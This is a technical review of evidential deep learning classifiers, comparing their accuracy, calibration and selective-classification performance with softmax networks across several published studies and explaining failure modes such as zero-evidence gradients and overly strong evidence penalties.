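Hayta and colleagues tested this on Google Speech Commands, a set of recordings of 30 spoken words. They trained a small speech network called MatchboxNet with nine combinations of output function and loss, five times each, for 200 epochs. They then let each network withhold its most uncertain answers, measured by the entropy of the mean, until 99.9% of the remaining answers were correct. Coverage is the share of recordings that the network still answers. The table shows six of the combinations. In the table, "evidential" means softplus evidence plus one.

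| Output and loss | Accuracy on all recordings | Coverage at 99.9% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, ordinary cross-entropy | 97.21% | 88% |
| Softmax, expected cross-entropy | 97.03% | 88% |
| Evidential, expected cross-entropy | 96.88% | 82% |
| Evidential, plug-in cross-entropy | 96.84% | 84% |
| Evidential, expected squared error | 96.55% | 81% |
| Evidential, plug-in squared error | 96.55% | 83% |

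The first two rows are the cleanest test of the theorem, because the two networks differ only in the loss. Their accuracies differ by 0.18 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs. Replacing the expected loss of an evidential network with its plug-in version changed accuracy by 0.04 points for cross-entropy and not at all for squared error. The coverage figures vary more, by up to about seven points either way, so the differences in coverage between the expected and plug-in versions mean little.

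The largest gap in accuracy, 0.66 points, is between ordinary softmax and the networks trained with the expected squared error. It's hard to attribute to any one cause because these networks had a different output function, a different loss and the evidence penalty, and the researchers also turned off weight decay (a penalty on large weights) wherever they used the evidence penalty. In another variant they dropped the evidence penalty and kept the weight decay, so that only the output function and the loss differed from softmax. This variant reached 96.68%, about half a point below softmax, so evidential training still seems to lower accuracy slightly on this dataset.

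Hayta and colleagues added the evidence penalty to the softmax network and ranked the answers by vacuity instead of entropy. Coverage at 99.9% accuracy rose from 62% to 80%, while accuracy on all recordings fell from 97.21% to 96.84%. As expected from the class-order argument, the penalty greatly changed the total concentration, and so which answers had high evidence, but it changed few of the answers themselves.

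Results on images are similar. In *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification*, Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki (2026) trained six evidential variants of ResNet-18, a standard image network, starting from weights learned on ImageNet. The variants differed in their loss, output function and regularization, and in whether they added one to the evidence. Over ten runs each, they had comparable accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, except that the exponential variant was less accurate than the others on CIFAR-100. Their confidence differed far more. On CIFAR-100, the proportion of wrong predictions with confidence above 0.8 ranged from 5.3% for one of the softplus variants to 18.2% for the exponential one.

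These experiments compare evidential networks with one another, and the only softmax baseline is an ensemble. On DermaMNIST, a set of about 10,000 images of skin lesions, two of the evidential networks scored 76.1% and 75.2%, and an ensemble of 50 networks trained with cross-entropy scored 79.7%. Averaging 50 networks usually raises accuracy by itself, so the gap of about four points may not come from evidential training. A single softmax network would have been a fairer comparison. The test set also has only 1,002 images, so sampling error alone is more than one percentage point for each score.

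### The 2018 results

Sensoy and colleagues reported test accuracy for their original method and six alternatives, following an experimental set-up from Louizos and Welling (2017), *Multiplicative Normalizing Flows for Variational Bayesian Neural Networks*. All the networks were versions of LeNet. The version for MNIST's handwritten digits had two convolutional layers with 20 and 50 filters, followed by a layer of 500 units. The larger version for CIFAR-10 had 192 filters in each convolutional layer, followed by a layer of 1,000 units. They trained the CIFAR-10 version on five of the ten classes (dog, frog, horse, ship and truck) and kept the other five as unfamiliar inputs.

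| Method | MNIST | Five CIFAR-10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax with weight decay | 99.4% | 76% |
| Softmax with dropout | 99.5% | 84% |
| Ensemble | 99.3% | 79% |
| Bayesian network, simple weight distribution (two versions) | 99.1%, 99.1% | 78%, 77% |
| Bayesian network, multiplicative noise | 99.3% | 84% |
| Evidential | 99.3% | 83% |

On MNIST, the evidential network's accuracy was within 0.2 points of every other method's. Sensoy and colleagues concluded that their changes do not reduce what the network can learn. They counted every prediction with no evidence as an error, even though such a prediction is effectively no answer, so the network's reported accuracy may be slightly too low.

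The result for the five CIFAR-10 classes is more surprising, because the evidential network was seven percentage points more accurate than the softmax network with weight decay. With 1,000 test images per class, that is a difference of about 350 images out of 5,000, far more than the choice of test images would explain. Sensoy and colleagues don't report how much accuracy varied between training runs.

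Regularization, meaning any technique that limits overfitting, is the most likely explanation. The ordinary softmax network scored eight points higher with dropout than with plain weight decay, without any Dirichlet output. The other method that reached 84% is Louizos and Welling's, which multiplies the weights by random factors during training, and they show that dropout corresponds to a special case of it. The two simpler Bayesian networks don't use multiplicative noise, and they scored within two points of weight decay alone. In this experiment, the networks trained with multiplicative noise did well, so the next question is whether the evidential network was also trained with it.

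The published description of the CIFAR-10 experiment doesn't mention dropout for the evidential network, but Sensoy's MNIST notebook for the same method randomly switches off half of the units in the last hidden layer during training. If the CIFAR-10 network was trained the same way, its 83% accuracy should be compared with the 84% for softmax with dropout, which leaves the evidential network with no advantage.

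The notebook's softmax network has the same architecture, dropout and weight decay as its evidential network, so their accuracies can be compared directly. After 50 epochs, the softmax network scored 98.86% on the test digits and the evidential one 98.80%. Over the last ten epochs, they averaged 98.94% and 98.81%, a difference of 13 digits out of 10,000. The notebook takes the class with the highest logit as the prediction, so it doesn't automatically count an output without evidence as an error. This is a single run of each network on an easy dataset, but the evidential loss did not improve accuracy here when the regularization was the same.

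The loss itself may still regularize the network, through the evidence penalty or the bounded squared error. Separating these effects from dropout would require training softmax and evidential networks on the five classes, each with and without dropout, and the 2018 table does not include all four combinations.

### Where recent gains come from

Newer evidential methods report much higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, and here too the Dirichlet output is only one of several changes. Mohammed, Daneshfar and Liò (2026), in *GEM-FI*, reached 93.75% on all ten classes, compared with 91.11% for an earlier evidential method called DAEDL and 83.55% for the standard one. Their network has a ResNet-18 at its base and makes a prediction as follows:

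1. Three output layers, or "heads", each turn the image's features into Dirichlet parameters by taking the exponentials of the logits.
2. A small "router" network gives each head a weight, and the method averages the means of the three Dirichlets with these weights.
3. A "gate" multiplies each class's probability by its own factor between 0.1 and 0.9, and the method rescales the results so that they sum to one.

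GEM-FI does not add 1 to the exponentials, so the mean of each head is in practice a softmax output. The prediction is therefore a weighted average of three softmax outputs with an adjustment for each class, and the main part of the loss is the ordinary cross-entropy of that prediction. A KL penalty with a weight of 0.0001 acts on the Dirichlet parameters, but most of what determines accuracy in this design would work the same way in a network with no Dirichlet interpretation.

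Unlike a change in S, the gate can change the predicted class. If the averaged probabilities are (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the gate's factors are (0.5, 0.9, 0.5), the products are (0.25, 0.36, 0.05), and the second class overtakes the first. DAEDL, by contrast, multiplies all of an image's logits by the same factor, which depends on how close the image's features are to those of the training data. A positive factor leaves the logits in the same order, so DAEDL predicts the same class as a softmax classifier with the same logits. Its accuracy advantage over the standard method therefore has to come from how its network learns the logits.

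Mohammed and colleagues also added the components of their method one after another and measured the accuracy at each stage:

| Components | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|
| Standard evidential network | 83.55% |
| With spectral normalization | 91.00% |
| With the gate as well | 93.34% |
| With three heads as well | 93.27% |
| Full GEM-FI | 93.75% |
| Full GEM-FI without spectral normalization | 92.10% |

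Spectral normalization limits how strongly each layer of a network can amplify changes in its input. It accounts for 7.45 of the 10.2 points between the first row and the full method, and any classifier can use it, including a softmax one. The gate adds another 2.34 points, while the three heads by themselves add nothing. The remaining 0.48 points come from several extra loss terms, some of which use artificial unfamiliar examples. But these gains depend on the order in which the components were added. Removing spectral normalization from the full method lowers the score by only 1.65 points, so the other components can make up for much of its absence.

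These results don't show that an evidential network is more accurate than a softmax network. Mohammed and colleagues report calibration figures for a softmax baseline, but no accuracy for an ordinary softmax ResNet-18. Their dropout network scored 82.84%, close to the standard evidential network's 83.55%, which fits the general pattern. Both scores are low for CIFAR-10. The ordinary network that Malinin and Gales trained in 2019 reached 92.0%. Its design was different, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the gain from 83.55% to 93.75% makes up for a weak starting point.

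Tuning also affects accuracy. Using four heads instead of three lowered GEM-FI's accuracy by about two points, to 91.71%, and using five gave 92.62%. The two-point drop is most of GEM-FI's 2.64-point gain over DAEDL. GEM-FI beat the best earlier evidential method in the comparison, which scored 93.13%, by 0.62 points, with a standard deviation of 0.36 points between GEM-FI's runs.

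## When does accuracy fall, and why?

On problems with many classes, a standard evidential network can be far less accurate than a softmax network. Pandey and colleagues trained an image network on CIFAR-100 with ReLU evidence, the squared-error loss and no evidence penalty. It classified about 36% of the test images correctly, nearly 40 percentage points below a softmax network. In the earlier conference version of the work, Pandey and Yu found that adding the penalty at a tenth of its usual strength cut accuracy to 1%, the same as guessing.

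The gap was smaller in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025), where the standard evidential network reached 45.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and a dropout network reached 65.9%. I-EDL, a variant that gives more weight to classes with little evidence, reached 66.4%, so a Dirichlet output does not necessarily lower accuracy by 20 points. Pandey and Yu attribute the loss of accuracy to training examples for which the network outputs no evidence.

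### The zero-evidence problem

Training changes each logit in proportion to the slope of the loss for that logit. In an evidential network, a logit affects the loss only through the evidence, so the slope is a product of two factors:

slope for the logit = slope for the concentration parameter × slope of the evidence function

ReLU, softplus and the exponential all flatten out as the evidence approaches zero. The gradient for each logit includes the slope of this activation as a factor, so it also goes to zero. If an example has no evidence for any class, the gradient is zero for every logit, and the example has no effect on the network, whatever its label. Pandey and Yu proved this for all three 2018 losses.

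They also demonstrated it by training the 2018 LeNet, without dropout, on four handwritten digits, using ReLU evidence, the squared error and no penalty. After a few steps, the network classified two of the digits correctly and output no evidence for the other two. Its accuracy then stayed at 50%, while a softmax network soon learned all four.

An example can reach this state even if it starts with plenty of evidence. Suppose the logits are (8, 1, −3) again, but the third class is correct. ReLU gives evidence of (8, 1, 0). With the marginal-likelihood loss, training lowers the first two logits, but it doesn't raise the third, because ReLU's slope is zero for negative logits. Once the first two logits reach zero, the example has no further effect on training. Training on other examples can still bring it out of this state, because all examples share the same weights, but this didn't happen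 with the four digits.

The evidence penalty can't help either, because it leaves out the correct class and only reduces the evidence for the others.

### ReLU, softplus and the exponential

The three evidence functions differ in how much of their range is flat. The table shows their slopes at four values of the logit.

| Logit | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
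| −1 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.99 | 148 |

With ReLU, learning stops when all the logits are negative. With softplus or the exponential, evidence never reaches zero, so learning slows down instead. Pandey and Yu recommend the exponential because its slope is larger than softplus's. For negative logits, though, the exponential's slope is at most twice as large, and at a logit of −5 the two slopes are almost equal.

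The exponential has a bigger advantage when the network is confidently wrong. Suppose a network with 100 classes outputs evidence of 1,000 for one wrong class and none for the others. If it uses ReLU or softplus, the slope of the marginal-likelihood loss for the wrong logit is 1/1,100, or about 0.0009. With the exponential, the slope is about 0.91, nearly the same as in a softmax network, so training corrects the mistake much faster.

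The remaining difference from softmax comes from the added one. For an exponential network trained with the marginal-likelihood loss, the slope for the correct logit is

(p̂ − 1) × e / (e + 1),

where p̂ is the expected probability of the correct class and e is its evidence. Softmax has no added one, so its slope is simply p̂ − 1. The extra factor is 0.99 when the evidence is 80, 0.5 when it is 1 and 0.01 when it is 0.01. The added one lets the network output "I don't know", but it also makes learning from those examples slow.

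### The arithmetic of many classes

The choice of loss changes the other factor, the slope of the loss with respect to the concentration parameter. The table gives this slope for the correct class when there is no evidence. The last column gives the slope with respect to the correct logit in a softmax network whose logits are all equal.

| Classes | Squared error | Marginal likelihood | Softmax cross-entropy |
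|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.19 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| 100 | −0.02 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| 1,000 | −0.002 | −0.999 | −0.999 |

With 100 classes, the squared-error slope is about a fiftieth of the softmax slope, and the evidence function reduces it further. The first unit of evidence raises the probability of the correct class from 0.01 to about 0.02. This barely changes the squared error, which depends on the absolute change in probability, but it changes a logarithmic loss much more because the probability has almost doubled. Pandey and Yu make the related argument that the upper limit of 2 on the squared-error loss restricts how strongly an example can influence training.

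A high expected probability also takes more evidence when there are more classes, because every class contributes one to the total. If only one class has evidence, an expected probability of 0.9 requires 9K − 10 units:

| Classes | Evidence needed | Logit with ReLU or softplus | Logit with the exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80 | 80 | 4.4 |
| 100 | 890 | 890 | 6.8 |
| 1,000 | 8,990 | 8,990 | 9.1 |

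To reach an expected probability of 0.9, a softmax network whose other logits are zero needs almost the same logits as an evidential network with an exponential output. A ReLU or softplus network needs logits in the hundreds or thousands, although the smaller starting total that Chen and colleagues propose would reduce them. But a prediction is correct whenever the right class has more evidence than any other, even if its expected probability is below 0.9. This is why softplus can still do well on CIFAR-100, where it reached 73.9% accuracy with the marginal-likelihood loss and no penalty.

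Small slopes alone do not ruin accuracy. With an exponential activation, squared-error loss and no penalty, Pandey and Yu's network reached 75.7% on CIFAR-100, the same as softmax. But a penalty weight of only 0.001 cut this to 43.0%, and 0.01 cut it to 1%. With 100 classes, the squared error's training signal is so weak that even a slight penalty can outweigh it.

### Why the penalty becomes too strong

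The penalty is also stronger when there are many classes, because each class is the wrong answer for most images. If an exponential network outputs one unit of evidence for each of 100 classes, then in a set of 100 images with one from each class, one image raises a given class's logit and 99 lower it.

With the marginal-likelihood loss alone, the slope of −0.495 for the one image cancels the slopes of 0.005 for each of the other 99. At full strength, the penalty adds about 0.146 to the slope for each of those 99 images, or 14.5 in total. It therefore pushes the logit down about 29 times as strongly as the correct label pushes it up. The same calculation gives a ratio of about 3 for 10 classes and 290 for 1,000.

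These ratios agree fairly well with the experiments. Multiplying them by the penalty weight gives about 30 for both CIFAR-10 with a weight of 10 and CIFAR-100 with a weight of 1. In Pandey and Yu's tests, the exponential network's accuracy at these weights fell to 23.3% on CIFAR-10 and 2.6% on CIFAR-100. With a tenth of those weights, it scored 94.0% and 72.7%. A weight that suits ten classes can therefore be far too high for a thousand.

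Pandey and Yu also counted how many of the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images had almost no evidence after training with a penalty weight of 1. Their limit was an average of 0.01 units per class, which corresponds to a vacuity of 0.99. All of the images were below this limit with ReLU, 97% with the exponential and 59% with softplus. These results don't fit the recommendation to use the exponential. A likely reason is that its steep slope strengthens the penalty as well as the loss. With ten units of evidence for one wrong class and none for the others, the penalty's slope for that logit is about 8.6 with the exponential and 0.86 with softplus.

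Accuracy can also fall when there are few classes. *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* reports 77.4% accuracy for the standard evidential network and 83.9% for a softmax network on a version of MNIST with added ambiguous digits. An ambiguous digit produces some evidence for a wrong class, so the penalty may reduce the evidence for many of these images. However, the evidential score had a standard deviation of 5.8 points between runs, so a few failed runs could account for much of the gap.

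### Rewarding evidence for the correct class

Pandey and Yu's remedy, a regularized evidential model called RED, uses the exponential and adds a third term to the loss:

−u × log e_c

Here e_c is the evidence for the correct class and u is the vacuity, which is treated as a fixed weight during training. The term's slope with respect to the correct logit is −u, because the logarithm cancels the exponential. The slope is −1 when there is no evidence, close to the −0.99 of a softmax network with 100 equally likely classes. It shrinks to −0.25 when the vacuity is 0.25, so the term has little effect once an example has plenty of evidence.

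The 2025 version, GRED, applies the same idea to other evidence functions by using the logit directly. The term is −u times the correct class's logit when that logit is negative, and zero otherwise. Pandey and colleagues also introduced an evidence function that equals exp(o) for negative logits and o + 1 for positive ones, so it has the exponential's slope where evidence is low, but large logits don't produce enormous evidence.

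Both versions work against part of the original design. Sensoy and colleagues wanted the evidence to shrink to zero on examples that the network can't classify correctly, but the new term raises the evidence for the labelled class on those examples, including any with wrong labels. In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) interpret the term as counting each label more heavily in a Bayesian update, and they call the use of vacuity as the weight a heuristic. They left RED out of their experiments because no trained networks were available, so most of the support for RED comes from its developers.

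### Does the repair reach softmax accuracy?

Pandey and Yu compared RED with softmax on three standard datasets and on mini-ImageNet, a few-shot task in which the network gets one or five labelled examples of each class. All the evidential networks in the table used the marginal-likelihood loss.

| Task and penalty weight | Softmax | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
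| MNIST, 1 | 99.2% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.8% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 95.4% | 41.4% | 95.2% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 0.001 | 75.7% | 61.3% | 74.5% | 76.1% | 76.4% |
| mini-ImageNet, one example, 0.1 | 57.9% | 31.2% | 48.9% | 56.4% | 58.0% |
| mini-ImageNet, five examples, 0.1 | 76.9% | 44.0% | 66.1% | 74.1% | 76.1% |

RED matches softmax accuracy to within one percentage point on every task, but there is no good evidence that it is more accurate than softmax. Its largest lead is 0.8 points, on CIFAR-100. RED's 76.4% there is the best test result among six penalty weights, while the softmax network has no such weight to choose.

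On CIFAR-10, ReLU networks trained with the squared error and no penalty averaged 95.4% accuracy, the same as softmax. The original combination of ReLU and squared error can therefore work well with ten classes. Adding a penalty with a weight of 1 lowered the average to 49.7%, with a standard deviation of almost 20 points across runs.

Accuracy on CIFAR-100 at different penalty weights, again with the marginal-likelihood loss, shows where RED makes a difference:

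| Penalty weight | ReLU | Softplus | Exponential | RED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.7% | 73.9% | 76.3% | 76.3% |
| 0.01 | 54.2% | 75.6% | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| 0.1 | 20.3% | 75.7% | 72.7% | 74.6% |
| 1 | 1.0% | 37.6% | 2.6% | 68.6% |

When the penalty's weight is 0.01 or less, the exponential network alone is as accurate as RED. RED's extra term helps when the penalty is strong, but it recovers only part of the lost accuracy. At a weight of 1, RED is 66 points more accurate than the plain exponential network but seven points less accurate than softmax. At 0.1, a softplus network without the extra term is more accurate than RED.

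Using the exponential and dropping the penalty would be the simplest way to keep accuracy high, but it would make vacuity much less useful as a warning. Pandey and Yu found that without the penalty, the network had low vacuity on all the test images. Users therefore have to choose a penalty weight that keeps vacuity informative without lowering accuracy too much, and RED gives them a wider range of weights to choose from.

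The 2025 experiments show the same pattern. The few-shot task was much harder, with all 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and a penalty weight of 1:

| Evidence function | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Softplus | 38.9% | 47.9% |
| Softplus with GRED | 46.6% | 74.1% |
| Exponential | 37.5% | 49.1% |
| Exponential with GRED | 46.5% | 77.0% |

GRED raised accuracy by 26 to 28 percentage points with five examples per class. On ordinary CIFAR-100 classification, where models using softplus or exponential activations already exceeded 75% accuracy, it added less than half a point.

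On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, both studies used a Swin Transformer, a larger and more modern network. In the 2023 study, the exponential scored 89.9% and RED 90.1%. In the 2025 study, adding GRED raised accuracy from 90.3% to 90.6% with softplus and from 90.0% to 90.6% with the exponential. ReLU scored 85.3% in the first study but only 33.1% in the second, so its accuracy seems to depend heavily on the details of training. Neither study reports a softmax result for this dataset.

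Pandey and colleagues included a softmax baseline in a test with 1,024 classes. They modified CodeFormer, a model that restores damaged photographs of faces by choosing one of 1,024 stored codes for each part of the image. They scored the restored images by peak signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is better. The original softmax model scored 21.90, the ReLU version 6.62 and the plain exponential version 21.46. GRED raised the exponential version to 21.79, and its best result with any evidence function was 21.84, just below softmax. The score rose to 22.33 when they blended the ten codes with the most belief wherever vacuity was high. But the comparison does not include a softmax model with similar blending, so the gain may come from the blending rather than the evidential output.

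## Does it reduce overconfidence on familiar inputs?

An evidential network that only matches softmax accuracy is worth using if its uncertainty is more informative than softmax confidence. For inputs like the training data, this involves two separate claims: the network's probabilities should match how often it is right (calibration), and its wrong answers should get higher uncertainty than its right ones (ranking).

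A network can be well calibrated even if its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. If it classifies 70% of images correctly and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.7, it is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone find the errors. If it gives every right answer a confidence of 0.4 and every wrong answer 0.3, it separates them perfectly, but neither number matches how often those answers are right. In the experiments so far, evidential training often replaced overconfidence with underconfidence, and there is little sign that it separates right answers from wrong ones better than softmax does.

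### Why evidential networks can be underconfident

Suppose an image in a ten-class problem belongs to its most likely class with probability 0.9, and the network outputs 100 units of evidence, divided in proportion to the true probabilities. The most likely class gets 90 units, so its concentration parameter is 91. The total concentration is 110, so the expected probability is 91/110, or about 0.83. The network is underconfident even though its evidence is in the correct proportions, because adding one to each class's evidence moves the expected probabilities towards an even split.

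The expected probability is a weighted average of the true probability and 1/K, where the weight on 1/K is the vacuity. Here the vacuity is 10/110 = 0.09, so the expected probability is 0.09 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.07 below the true probability. The table shows the expected probability for other amounts of evidence and numbers of classes, with the true probability fixed at 0.9.

| Units of evidence | 2 classes | 10 classes | 100 classes |
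|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.46 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.82 |

With enough evidence, the 1 added to each class's evidence hardly matters, but penalties in the loss limit how much evidence a network outputs. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026), in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*, derived this limit for the expected cross-entropy with an unmasked KL penalty, the loss that Belief Matching uses. If the network is flexible enough, the average loss is lowest when each class's parameter is 1 + ν × (true probability of the class), where ν is 1/λ. They interpret ν as the number of observations that each label counts for. A penalty weight of λ = 0.01 gives ν = 100, so even a perfectly trained network would output a probability of 0.83 in the example. More training data would not change this, because ν does not depend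 on the size of the training set.

The masked penalty of the standard method also causes underconfidence, but in a different way. Suppose there are two classes, the loss is the marginal likelihood plus the masked penalty with λ = 1, and the label for a given input varies. Minimizing the average loss gives these outputs:

| True probability of the likelier class | Evidence for it | Expected probability | Vacuity |
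|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 48.5 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 3.6 | 0.82 | 0.36 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The less likely class gets no evidence in any row. When its label appears, the penalty counts all the evidence for the more likely class as misleading, so even a small share of such labels keeps the evidence low. If the label never varied, the evidence would grow without limit and the underconfidence would disappear.

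The pull towards an even split is deliberate. Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, explain the trade-off with a two-class example. Someone who has seen a single case, of class 1, would estimate the probability of class 1 from the raw counts as 1, with no uncertainty. Adding one count per class changes the estimate to 2/3. The added counts bias the estimate, but the bias is negligible when there are many observations and useful when there are few.

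A user could undo the pull by dividing each class's evidence by the total evidence, without adding one to each class. In the ten-class example, this gives 90/100, the correct probability. But an image with only 0.9 units of evidence for one class and 0.1 for another would also get a probability of 0.9, even though it has almost no evidence. Underconfidence on familiar images therefore comes partly from the same added ones that keep probabilities cautious on images with little evidence.

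### Measured calibration

Pandey and colleagues compared the calibration of a standard evidential network on CIFAR-100 with that of GRED, their method that rewards evidence for the correct class. At most penalty weights the two had similar calibration errors, and both became more underconfident as the weight increased. At a weight of 1, GRED had an expected calibration error of 26.4% and an accuracy of about 70%. If nearly all of that error was underconfidence, its average confidence was about 44%.

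At the same weight, the standard network had a much lower calibration error, 1.6%, but its accuracy had fallen to 34.3%. It gave nearly equal probabilities to all the classes for many images, so its low confidence matched its low accuracy. Pandey and colleagues warn that calibration error can mislead when a network collapses in this way, and they leave the underconfidence of evidential networks to future work.

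Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki found a more extreme case when they trained evidential networks on CIFAR-100 from random starting weights. When they increased the penalty gradually, training succeeded and the calibration error was about 0.075. Without the gradual increase, accuracy fell to 1%, the same as guessing, and the calibration error fell to about 0.0025. A network that gives each of 100 classes a probability of 0.01 is right 1% of the time, so it is almost perfectly calibrated.

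In this collapse, the total concentration grew to around ten million, giving a vacuity of 0.00001. The output therefore indicated overwhelming support for an even split between 100 classes, although the network had learned nothing about the images. Vacuity was high in the collapse that Pandey and colleagues observed. Calibration error was low in both cases, so it is informative only alongside accuracy.

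Grefsrud and colleagues avoided some of the problems of measuring calibration by generating their own data. Their points lie in a plane, and the probability of each of two classes depends only on the distance from the centre. Because they knew this probability at every point, they could compare each method's output with it directly instead of sorting predictions into bins. They tested six methods with between 250 and 10,000 training points. The methods included an evidential network, an ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and two statistical methods that are not neural networks.

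All six methods were reasonably well calibrated where most of the training points lay, and they improved with more data. The evidential network was neither clearly better nor clearly worse than the others. Two features of the test probably helped it. With only two classes, the 1 added to each class's evidence has little effect, as the first table shows. The researchers also trained each neural method 20 times and kept the run with the lowest loss on held-out data, which would hide the failed runs that evidential training occasionally produces.

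Grefsrud and colleagues also found that the evidential network's uncertainty rose with more training data, while that of the other five methods fell or stayed constant. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the class probability, averaged over the test points. According to Carlotti and colleagues' theorem, the penalty weight alone determines the ideal amount of evidence. This explains why more data might not reduce the network's uncertainty, but not why it would increase it. Grefsrud and colleagues call the network's uncertainties hard to interpret and caution against generalizing from so few artificial datasets.

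### Similar accuracy, different confidence

The choice of loss and output function strongly affects confidence. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki trained six evidential variants on CIFAR-100. The variant with the smallest share of high-confidence errors used squared error and softplus, without adding one to the evidence, and its confidence closely matched its accuracy. The exponential variant did add one, but it had the largest share of these errors and was clearly overconfident. Adding one therefore doesn't always prevent overconfidence, because an exponential output can produce so much evidence that the addition makes no practical difference.

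The variants ranked differently on DermaMNIST, a set of skin-lesion images. There the exponential variant was almost perfectly calibrated and had the smallest share of high-confidence errors. The worst variant used softplus, the expected cross-entropy and a penalty on the total concentration. No variant was best on all four datasets, so a user can't rely on results from other data to choose a well-calibrated design.

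Accuracy is a poor guide to confidence, as two of these networks show. On DermaMNIST, the expected cross-entropy network was about one percentage point more accurate than the exponential one, but its negative log-likelihood was much worse, at 1.71 compared with 0.72. This measure averages the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, so lower is better and confident mistakes count heavily. The two values correspond to geometric mean probabilities for the correct class of about 0.18 and 0.49.

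A fair test of calibration would also include temperature scaling, which adjusts the logits by a single constant and worked well for the ConvNeXt image classifier. It requires no new training and does not change accuracy. Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki set aside a tenth of their data for procedures such as temperature scaling but report no results for it. Pandey and colleagues compared calibration only among evidential networks. Neither study therefore shows whether evidential training calibrates a network better than this much simpler correction.

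### Withholding uncertain answers

In selective classification, a system answers only when its uncertainty is below a threshold and leaves the other inputs to a person or another system. Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions, 900 right and 100 wrong. The user withholds the 200 most uncertain predictions, of which 70 are wrong. The remaining 800 contain 770 right answers and 30 wrong ones, so the system answers 80% of the inputs (its coverage) with 96.25% accuracy.

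The network is still 90% accurate over all 1,000 inputs. Withholding its answers on 200 of them avoids 70 wrong answers but also loses 130 right ones. If a person who is right 95% of the time answers those 200 instead, the combined system gets 770 + 190 = 960 right.

In this example, withholding 200 predictions at random would remove about 20 errors and leave accuracy at 90%. A perfect ranking would remove all 100 errors and raise accuracy to 100%. Only the order of the uncertainty scores matters here, not their calibration, so an underconfident network can be excellent at selective classification.

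Pandey and colleagues report accuracy on CIFAR-100 for only the network's most confident predictions. The last row of the table below gives the best possible result for a network with 76% overall accuracy.

| Share of images answered | 20% | 50% | 70% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 98.5% | 90.6% | 77.7% | 70.3% | 55.5% |
| Exponential | 99.2% | 96.5% | 90.5% | 86.2% | 75.8% |
| Exponential with GRED | 99.4% | 96.4% | 90.5% | 86.3% | 76.0% |
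| Perfect ranking | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 76.0% |

The ranking is useful but far from perfect. GRED misclassifies 2,400 of the 10,000 test images. At 80% coverage, it withholds its answers on 2,000 images, but only about 1,300 of those answers are wrong, so about 1,100 errors remain among the answers it gives. At 50% coverage, about 180 errors remain.

GRED's extra term barely affects the ranking. At 50% coverage, the plain exponential network is ahead by seven images out of 5,000, although Pandey and colleagues write that GRED equals or beats the best alternative at every level of coverage. The comparison does not include a softmax network, so it can't show whether either version ranks errors better than softmax confidence.

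They also tested the harder task with one training example for each of 100 classes. Answering only when vacuity was below 0.6 raised accuracy from roughly 50% to more than 90%. Vacuity therefore helps predict errors on this task, but the threshold's usefulness depends on how many images fall below it.

### Selective classification on skin lesions

Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki report both coverage and accuracy for DermaMNIST. They compared the two evidential networks described above with a Dirichlet that they fitted to the outputs of 50 softmax networks. They did not train an evidential network for this last method. For each image, they calculated the mean and variance of each class's probability across the 50 networks and solved the Dirichlet's variance formula for the total concentration:

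S = m(1 − m) / variance − 1

They averaged the results over the classes. As in ensemble distillation, more disagreement between the networks gives a lower total concentration.

All three methods ranked images by the Dirichlet's total variance, the sum of the variances of the class probabilities. The researchers chose each threshold on a separate set of images so that about 10% of the answers there were wrong, and applied it to the 1,002 test images. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the researchers' counts and accuracies.

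| | Expected cross-entropy, softplus | Squared error, exponential | 50 softmax networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all images | 76.1% | 75.2% | 79.7% |
| Coverage | 63% | 56% | 70% |
| Accuracy on answered images | 91.3% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Right answers kept | 76% | 68% | 79% |
| Wrong answers withheld | 77% | 81% | 65% |

All three thresholds raised accuracy to around 90%, but each evidential network withheld more than a third of the images, about half of which it had classified correctly.

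Franzen and Pourkamali-Anaraki conclude that the variance from the 50 networks separates right answers from wrong ones better. The counts at these thresholds don't clearly support this. Compared with the expected cross-entropy network, the ensemble kept three percentage points more of its right answers but withheld 12 points fewer of its wrong ones. Its higher coverage comes at least partly from making fewer errors. The thresholds also differ in strictness, so we can't tell from one point on each curve which method separates right and wrong answers better.

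The expected cross-entropy network shows that a model can rank its predictions by uncertainty fairly well even when it is poorly calibrated. Its probabilities were by far the worst of the three, but it withheld 77% of its errors while keeping 76% of its right answers. A user could rely on it to choose which images to send to a dermatologist, but could not read its confidence as a probability.

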